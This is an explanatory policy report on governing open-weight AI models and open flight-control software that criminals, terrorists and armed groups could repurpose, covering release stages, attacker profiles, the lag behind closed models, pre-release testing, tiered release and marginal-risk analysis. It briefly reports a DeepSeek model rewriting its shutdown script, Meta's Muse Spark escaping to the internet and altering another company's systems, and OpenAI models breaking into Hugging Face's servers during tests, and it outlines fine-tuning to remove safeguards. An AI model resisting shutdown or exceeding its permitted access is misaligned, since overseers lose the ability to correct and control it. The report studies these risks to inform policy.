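# Governing open-source AI models and software that non-state actors can repurpose for harm

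## Open models, open software and the people who might misuse them

Open-weight AI models have weights that anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Developers publish many such models, much as programmers have for decades published the code of ordinary software, including software that flies drones and steers robots. Both are dual-use, meaning they have beneficial and harmful uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in a company's software can help an engineer repair them or a thief break in. Publishers usually cannot tell who downloads a file or why, so criminals, terrorists and armed groups can obtain the same models and code as hospitals and universities. People disagree about what developers, companies and governments should do about this.

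People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a website or an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). Because the developer keeps the weights, it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some customers, change the model or switch it off. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum from in-house use to the full release of weights, data and code. On this account, the important boundary is the point where the weights become downloadable, because the developer has none of those controls over other people's copies.

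"Open source" is an older and stricter term. In software it means code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that the label overstates the openness of most AI releases. A company that publishes weights often withholds its training data and much of its code, so outsiders can alter the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has written one for AI that also requires a description of the training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included such a description.

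People still loosely call open-weight models "open source". When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it described the model as "open-weight" on the model card, *Kimi K3*, but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported an open-source release. The difference matters little for misuse, because someone who wants to repurpose a model mainly needs the weights and can do without the original training data.

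### From developer to user

Kimi K3 is a good example of how a model passes from its developer to everyone else. While Moonshot was training it, the company alone decided what data to use, whether to publish, and which safeguards to add, meaning measures inside or around the model intended to stop it from helping with harm. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot opened K3 to customers through its own website, apps and API. In its launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters (effectively, weights). It conceded that K3 trailed two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until then K3 was in effect a closed model because, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves.

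Moonshot uploaded the weights on schedule to Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. A repository is a website that stores and distributes models or code. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Hugging Face can refuse a file, take one down or require users to register before downloading it. But it has many models to monitor. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site by July 2025.

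From 27 July anyone with a copy of K3 could duplicate or shrink it, and no organisation controls this stage. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with less precision, which loses some quality. Moonshot had already done much of this. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight, whereas the common sixteen-bit format would need 5.6 terabytes.

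Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on selected data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while others use fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Some developers also supply separate filters that screen requests and answers, but whoever runs the model can leave them off.

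The model's size starts to matter when someone wants to run it. Moonshot AI recommends serving K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations. This recommendation is for efficiency, and K3 can run on fewer, but even a modest installation is far beyond a home computer. K3 consists largely of 896 component networks called experts. It uses only 16 of them at a time, but the machine normally has to keep all of them in memory. Organisations with suitable machines can run the model privately, and hardware companies make this easier. Dell, for example, offers K3 for one of its server lines. Everyone else can use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers for paying customers. The provider can monitor requests and turn customers away, much as the developer of a closed model can.

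Finally, somebody may build the model into a product, such as a coding assistant or a robot that takes spoken orders. The manufacturer decides what goes into the product, and the buyer may be able to change it later. By then the model may have been modified several times in several countries, and Casper and colleagues note that such long supply chains make it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm.

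Open flight-control software reaches users in a similar way. ArduPilot and PX4 are two well-known open-source autopilots, programs that read a drone's sensors and adjust its motors to keep it on course. The Robot Operating System, despite its name, is a collection of open-source tools that engineers use to build software for many kinds of robot. Each project's maintainers decide which changes enter the official version, and a repository such as GitHub distributes it. They do not control other versions, because anyone may copy the code and develop it separately. A manufacturer or hobbyist then loads a version onto the machine as firmware, the built-in software that operates a device.

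Unlike a large AI model, this software runs on a cheap circuit board, and a programmer can read and edit its code directly, without a training run. But it does nothing without an airframe, motors, batteries and usually a radio, which users have to buy from suppliers.

### Who the non-state actors are

A non-state actor is a person or group acting outside any government. Those relevant here have harmful aims but otherwise differ widely. Zhang criticises AI developers for testing models against misuse without specifying whom they have in mind, and proposes describing each possible adversary by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money, and time horizon. A group's aims also matter because they determine what it wants a model or a drone for. Means and aims together suggest four rough types.

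Lone individuals act from grievance, ideology or greed, typically with a computer or two and little money. They can download any published model, run and fine-tune small ones at home, and put open firmware on a hobby drone. They need less skill because other people have already posted models with the safeguards removed. To use K3 at full size, they would have to rent it, which would make them a provider's customer. However, someone with little money may still know a great deal. A single trained virologist knows more about pathogens than a gang of two hundred, which is a good reason to assess knowledge separately from money and organisation.

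Criminal businesses want income, so they divide labour, buy tools that earn more than they cost, and sell services to one another. Once a large open model is published, a fraud ring or ransomware gang could manage every later stage itself, including fine-tuning the model on rented servers and charging other criminals for access. However, it would probably rent most of its computing under false names from companies that can cut it off.

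Terrorist organisations use violence against civilians for political or religious ends. Some have money and educated recruits, but security services are looking for them. A large order of chips would draw attention, and prolonged use of one provider's servers might too. They can still download models, do modest fine-tuning, run medium-sized models on ordinary hardware, and adapt a small number of commercial drones.

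Of the non-state groups, those that hold territory, like the Houthis in Yemen, are most like governments. They collect taxes, run workshops and may have the backing of a foreign state. They want a lot of equipment because they are fighting wars. Such a group could run its own servers, employ programmers and install modified flight-control software in hundreds of drones, but it would still depend on imported chips, motors and radios.

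These are estimates based on each stage's cost and visibility, and a rich sponsor or one gifted recruit can make them wrong. Almost certainly none of the four can train a model of K3's class, so each depends on a developer to publish one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The models such groups can download are roughly as capable as the best closed models were some months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regards this gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months for cyberattack skills.

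*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate. It measures how many days before the release of an open model's weights a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time. K3 was 95 days behind at release. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, but 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, so it is always smallest on release day.

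Averaging over many days removes that distortion. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and calculated how long ago a closed model had first surpassed it. The lag averaged four months. Because test scores carry some error, Epoch counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

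The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch AI also reports that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and plausibly suggests that their developers may tune them more aggressively to public tests.

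How far the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to lag depends heavily on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It was five months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks. On a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a long attack on its own, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. CAISI's results also varied for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

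Later cyber estimates are similar. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open model six to seven months behind in October, but warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The same caution applies to CAISI's preliminary cyber score for K3, which came from a single benchmark. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found a model whose weights came out in November comparable to a closed one from June.

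These figures suggest that open models trail closed ones by about three to eight months. They probably understate the gap to the strongest closed models, since developers do not release all of those. The lag shows no clear trend. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than in 2026, while AISI's cyber estimate was six to ten months through most of 2025, then fell to four to seven and has roughly held since. Risk changes even when the lag is steady, because open models keep improving along with closed ones. People with only a home computer have to wait slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

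### Where to act

People who accept all of this still disagree about where to intervene. Some think developers should withhold the weights of a dangerous model until they have good evidence that the risks are manageable, because nobody can recall the copies after release. Defenders of open release reply that publication does more good than harm, especially for researchers who find and fix weaknesses, and that governments should focus on making attacks fail whatever tools the attackers have. Others would intervene at the control points between publication and harm, where an organisation can check, refuse or report, by placing duties on repositories, inference providers, sellers of parts and makers of the machines.

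## The case for controlling models before release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote the framework together and published it in November 2026. Z.ai publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so not everyone who wants more control before release opposes openness.

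The argument for controlling models before release does not depend on proof that a particular model is dangerous. A developer that wrongly holds back a safe model delays its benefits by some months and can correct the mistake by publishing, but one that wrongly publishes a dangerous model cannot undo the release. It makes sense to gather more evidence before risking the permanent mistake, provided that waiting does not do too much harm.

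Flaws discovered after a developer publishes a model's weights remain in the copies already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can roll back all of these copies or ensure they all receive safety updates. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, so it cannot easily learn from that use before it publishes the next one.

The safeguards on an open model may not last, since people can run it without the filters and often undo its safety training with a little fine-tuning. Researchers are working on safeguards that are harder to remove, but one person who removes them can share the altered model with others.

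Modified versions also make any test of the original model less useful. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a model that passed its safety evaluation may have many modified versions that would have failed, and no mechanism exists for testing these before people use them. Someone can attack a closed model in the same way through a fine-tuning service, but the provider can detect the attempt and cut off access.

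Repositories and inference providers can still restrict a model after its weights are published, but they can't control copies that people run privately. Supporters of early control therefore conclude that the last dependable opportunity to prevent misuse is before the weights are public.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

One common way to test a model's safety is to ask it for help with something harmful and record how often it refuses. The refusal rate is little help in judging a model whose weights are about to become public, because the most worrying users will run a version that does not refuse. Tse and colleagues therefore consider it necessary for developers to attack their own models before open release, using fine-tuning and other modifications, and to measure what the altered versions can do. Some counter-terrorism specialists would also expect developers to publish the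 results. If the safeguards could be removed and the model was highly capable without them, the developer would restrict the release or cancel it.

A few companies have already done much of this. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American company, tested Inkling and Inkling-Small, two language models it released in 2026. The company ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks beyond what existing open models offered, so the company published the weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. It postponed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not substantially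 more dangerous than existing ones.

Both companies judged their models against what people could already obtain. That is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can easily get an equally dangerous one. But this test becomes easier to pass each time someone publishes a stronger model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable by itself, and they recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

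Testing only the hosted version of a model can mislead a developer. In November 2026 Concordia AI reported on a DeepSeek model that sometimes tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down. It did so in 12 per cent of cases with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The test concerned the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by criminals, but anyone who downloads a model's weights gets them without the provider's filters.

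Even a thorough test has a limit. Zhang cites David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian parliamentarians in February 2026 that existing tests could show a system to be dangerous but could not show it to be safe. If he is right, "demonstrated safety" can only mean that capable people tried hard to get dangerous help from the model and failed. How reassuring their failure is depends on how hard they tried and whom they were imitating.

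### Matching the test to the attacker

Zhang wants developers to choose, before testing begins, which adversary they will imitate, and to rate that adversary on the taxonomy's six attributes, each of which has four or five levels. Technical sophistication, for example, ranges from typing requests into an existing service, through running a model and altering its weights, to inventing new methods. Money ranges from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.

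Two of Zhang's examples show why the extra detail is useful. One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory but hardly any money. The other is a gang of five criminals with rented equipment, a moderate budget and better AI skills, who know little about their target and want to be paid within a week. A developer that described both as "moderately capable" might test its model the same way for each. Because the researcher already has the scientific knowledge, Zhang would ask people trained in biology to use the model for planning. For the gang, testers would measure how much the model speeds up research on a target and makes up for missing expertise.

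The profile also affects how long and expensive a test should be. A patient group with money can put the same problem to a model a hundred times and keep the best answer, so testers who allow five attempts may underestimate what such a group can do. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve developers and found many of their descriptions of adversaries too vague to settle such questions. Some used labels like "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three policies described no adversary. Zhang proposes that developers publish their profiles in advance and that independent auditors check whether the tests match. A public registry would then show which kinds of attacker nobody has tested for.

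Open weights make it harder to judge an attacker's abilities by its budget, because attackers can share modified models. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning costs between $1 million and $10 million, and cites a study of forty terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Groups with budgets that small could not pay for the fine-tuning, but they could download a model that someone else had modified. A profile of a poorly funded attacker should therefore include whatever better-funded attackers are likely to give away.

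### Releasing weights in tiers and stages

Safety tests are of little use unless their results can change how a model is released. Özcan and colleagues would make a model's degree of openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer might give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. It could also offer a sandbox, where people can experiment with the model without obtaining the weights. Government AI safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous to release at any level of openness.

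The sandbox is the safer arrangement because a verified researcher who downloads the weights can leak them, and a leak is as hard to reverse as a public release.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and suitable for full release, if its risk would be broadly acceptable even with its safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access or widens it gradually. In the red zone, where the model has crossed a red line in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates it.

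To choose a zone, reviewers consider where people will run the model, who might exploit it, and what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. They weigh these against society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. For instance, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where organisations fix their systems quickly. Tse and colleagues recommend lower danger thresholds for open weights, because publishing them removes several controls and gives more potential attackers access. A capability that is acceptable in a closed model may therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

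They prefer an overall judgement to a formula for combining the four considerations, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to judge, because weights published in a well-defended country also reach people who can attack poorly defended countries.

A developer can also move to full release in stages. Thinking Machines suggests giving selected defenders early access, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Before publishing the weights, the developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, which provides many of the benefits of open weights while the developer can still monitor and block what they do. Casper and colleagues add that partial access reveals unexpected uses while the developer can still change its safeguards or plans.

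Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in roughly this way in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, other users got access later, and the weights came last. In September, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute, but its objection is a fair reminder that a company can go through every stage and still make a questionable final decision.

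Staged release also achieves little if the date of the last stage is fixed in advance. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it promised to release the weights on a set date, so evidence from the eleven days of hosted access could have delayed or stopped the release only if the company broke its promise. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

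DeepSeek has come closest to writing down such conditions. On 3 December 2026 it published a summary of a policy under which approval for its hosted service no longer implies approval to release the weights. The company would test every model intended for open release without the service's safeguards, in four areas: cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it would assign one of three levels, as the Chinese news site 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) explains:

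| Level | Ability in the area tested | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Further analysis of whether the model approaches a red line |
| L3 | Level with the leading models or better | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

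刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek would need approval from an internal ethics committee of at least seven people to release weights at L2 or L3. The committee is drawn from DeepSeek's own management and staff, with outside experts joining when needed, so the company would largely be judging itself. The policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the following day. It shows that a leading open-weight developer can write down reasons for withholding a model, but it does not yet show that the developer will act on them.

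### One review for open and closed models

Voluntary policies bind only the companies that adopt them. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants governments to require a review. He objects that the American government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. He considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but would assess them the same way as closed ones and ban any model that failed.

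MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He thinks that business decision is no reason to excuse the newer model from testing.

Reviewing an open model before release would still yield useful information, even though anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards, if the review also tested the model with those safeguards removed. Some people object that removable safeguards make review pointless, but this applies mainly to reviews that look only at refusals. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. The comparison is weaker than he suggests,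 because the provider of a closed model can close the account of a user who does this.

Open and closed models could therefore take the same tests but have different pass marks. Reviewers could give a closed model some credit for controls that its developer will keep. An open model would get no such credit, so it would sometimes fail where a closed one passed. This would combine MacCarthy's proposal with the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend.

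A ban would be most effective before publication, when the developer still held the only copies. MacCarthy believes it could also work afterwards, because many people would need a repository such as Hugging Face to obtain the weights or a large cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. He argues that, like bans on guns and on child sexual abuse material, it could do good without stopping everybody. If it were lawful, such a ban would probably deter ordinary businesses far more than a criminal group that already had a copy and its own computers.

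### What if a rival publishes anyway?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm from publishing it is 20 units. Three months of testing would avert this harm, but each month of delay would lose 5 units of benefits, or 15 in all. On these numbers the developer should wait, though whether delay is worthwhile also depends partly on what other developers do.

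Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway, causing the same harm. Delay would then prevent the harm only half the time, so the expected saving falls to 10 units, less than the 15 units lost by waiting. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival release is below 25 per cent. Imperfect tests also reduce the saving. If three months of work would catch only half of such dangers, the saving would be 10 units even without a rival.

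The main objection to restraint by a single developer is that others may release similar models anyway, and events have given it some support. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks of OpenAI's careful release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Restraint in one country may also have little effect on developers in another. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

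However, the calculation treats the 15 units as a fixed loss, which describes the developer's position better than the public's. When a rival publishes an equivalent model, the developer may lose customers, but users can use the rival's model and lose little from the delay. If any rival release came at the start of the three months, the public would lose the 15 units only in the half of cases where no rival appeared. Its expected loss would be 7.5 units, less than the 10 that waiting saves. Competition can therefore make delay unattractive to a company even when it is still worthwhile for everyone else, which is a reason for a government to require the delay.

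The objection also applies much more to developers whose models are weaker than several published ones, because withholding those models protects almost nobody. If a model would be the strongest open model by a wide margin, withholding it may give defenders several months until a rival catches up. The present gap between open and closed models exists largely because the companies with the strongest models do not publish their weights.

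Common standards could make waiting worthwhile again, even for the company. If a rule binding all the main developers cut the chance of a rival release from 50 to 10 per cent, the expected saving from waiting would rise to 18 units. Each developer might accept such a rule even if it refused to wait alone. MacCarthy proposes making access to the American market depend on passing the review, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply and the US government something to bargain with in talks with China. He thinks agreement with China is feasible on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, since the two countries already cooperate against online scam centres.

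Chinese developers already share some common ground. DeepSeek's policy and the framework Z.ai helped write both use red lines from an earlier document by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But DeepSeek also defines its levels by comparing its models with other companies' models. If a less careful rival published a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, and would then need only a routine evaluation.

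## The case for open release and stronger defences

Supporters of open release think that withholding a model leaves most defenders with weaker tools than they could have had, while determined attackers find a model elsewhere, so they don't see it as the cautious choice. They would rather let developers publish and put the effort into making attacks fail.

The best-known statement of this view is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), dated 24 July. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter, and 235 companies had signed it by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

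### The letter of July 2026

The signers begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many American military and scientific systems. They expect open models to spread in the same way. A company could run a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a leading closed one only for problems that needed it. Developers, chip makers and cloud companies would face more competition, and customers would not be tied to one supplier.

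The signers concede that developers cannot control weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still consider a ban the wrong response because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that outsiders can examine an open model for weaknesses, whereas a closed one may fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

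The signers' other security argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The month before, the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Any security team that relied on those models had to find a replacement. A team with downloaded weights could have carried on, but the government would also be unable to withdraw a copy that a criminal had downloaded.

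The signers want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas supporters of early control want developers to produce evidence of safety first. Waiting for harm is riskier with open models because developers cannot recall them after release, as manufacturers can with some other products.

Most of the signers have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Forlini suggests that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, which builds a coding service on other companies' models, would welcome the downward pressure that Chinese models put on prices. Hugging Face distributes open models, and Dell sells servers for them. Some signers, such as the Linux Foundation, are non-profits.

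Google and OpenAI, which depend mainly on closed models, both signed late, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Forlini suspects that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Anthropic, by contrast, would benefit from restrictions on open models because they would weaken its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has called this kind of scrutiny potential regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Because companies on both sides have a financial interest, the number of signatures is poor evidence about safety.

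Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees with much of the letter. In Anthropic's reply, he opposes a ban, partly because it would bind legitimate American businesses, and criminals are unlikely to be among them. He accepts that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He mainly disagrees about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He wants developers to establish this by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

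### What people gain from open weights

Some research is impossible through a hosted service. People who study how a model reaches its answers often need its weights and internal calculations, as Tse and colleagues point out, and an API does not usually provide these. Companies also regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating an experiment, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adds that safety filters can obstruct legitimate work. For example, researchers who simulate how people behave online need a model that will produce abusive language.

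Open release also benefits users by letting them run a model themselves and alter it. A hospital can process patient records on its own computers without sending them to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can fine-tune a model for it. If organisations adapt their models differently, one mistake is less likely to affect them all.

These benefits have limits. Releasing a model's weights does not disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot fully check where its biases came from or whether that data included test questions. A very popular open model can become a single point of failure, because its flaws pass into the products built on it. Kapoor and colleagues found that the economic benefits were largely undocumented.

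According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Few people on either side would object. The two sides disagree about the most capable models, where both the benefits and the possible harm are larger.

### Measuring the extra risk

DeepSeek's release policy rates a model partly by comparing it with models that people can already obtain. Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues developed a fuller version of this comparison based on marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what would exist without it. An open model that repeats what is already on Wikipedia adds little or no risk.

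Their method has six steps. A convenient example is targeted phishing, in which an attacker tailors an email to trick a particular person into, say, revealing a password.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. Here it might be a fraudster with few technical skills who plans the campaign and leaves the writing to a language model.
2. Establish the existing risk. Fraudsters wrote convincing emails long before language models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much damage those already do.
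3. Examine the existing defences. Email services filter suspicious messages, and operating systems warn users about unsafe programs. Many of these checks work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst asks whether an open model gets more fraud past those defences than the alternatives would. Cheaper writing is not enough by itself if the filters still catch the messages.
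5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, for instance by using language models to recognise fraudulent emails.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether the filters will keep working as the emails improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to grade earlier research, including Hazell's 2023 study of phishing with language models. They judged that Hazell had described the threat clearly but had covered the existing risk and possible new defences only in part. He had not shown that open models could get around the protections in email services and operating systems. They graded seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They stress that the studies did not establish an extra risk from openness but were not necessarily wrong.

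The marginal risk of an open model depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fraudster catches one victim a week by writing emails by hand, eight with a closed model that refuses some requests, and ten with an open model. The open model then adds nine victims a week compared with writing by hand, but two compared with the closed model. If an equally good open model is already available, releasing another adds none. People who quote different figures for the risk may therefore disagree only about the baseline.

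Findings on marginal risk also differ by type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, some of the models ran on a phone, and victims had already suffered harm.

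Their conclusion about software flaws is out of date. They illustrated it with a short piece of code in which both ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 spotted the same error. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had combined several previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Those were OpenAI's own models, but open models have been trailing closed ones by months. The method still works if someone repeats the assessment as models improve.

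Even a good estimate of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### The American government's approach

The American government took a similar position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report prepared for President Biden by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA compared three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring open models while preparing to act, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. It recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

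Under this plan, officials would collect evidence through research and, if necessary, compulsory audits. They would compare it with thresholds for action and could then restrict access or take other measures. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. It also saw a flaw in relying on evidence, because researchers mostly study models that are already public and so might prove a model dangerous only after its release.

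NTIA's partial answer was to watch the leading closed models, since similar abilities tend to appear in open ones later. If the lag is now about three to eight months, the government would have roughly that long to notice a dangerous ability, decide how to respond and act.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. By mid-2026 officials were intervening in individual releases, but mostly of closed models. They had removed Anthropic's models from the market and worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration was also completing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, as MacCarthy complains.

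After Kimi K3 appeared, officials weighed restrictions on Chinese open models. The Treasury Secretary also threatened sanctions over distillation (training one model on another's outputs) that amounts to theft of American intellectual property. These responses have little in common with NTIA's plan, under which officials would have gathered evidence and compared it with thresholds before intervening.

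### Would restriction push people elsewhere?

Santana Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models is likely to move the risk instead of reducing it if governments don't provide a supervised alternative. He expects more people to use AI through unofficial channels, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments would then see less of what people do with AI.

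His case about dependence is fairly strong. He cites research that found public cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A country without the chips cannot train a leading model, but its government or universities can download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers. Without that option, many would have to send their data to a foreign service.

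The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, but someone who uses a cheap foreign service still depends on the provider's decisions and on the laws of the country where it operates.

The evidence that restriction drives people towards less governed models is much weaker. Santana Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. This proves that some buyers evade export controls, but not that the controls failed to reduce the total supply, and evidence about chips may not apply to models. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Employees breaking workplace rules are quite different from a criminal or a government department responding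 to a ban on open weights. The more than two million public models on Hugging Face make enforcement harder, but their number is not evidence of where users would go. He offers no data tracking the same users before and after a restriction on open weights, which would be a better test.

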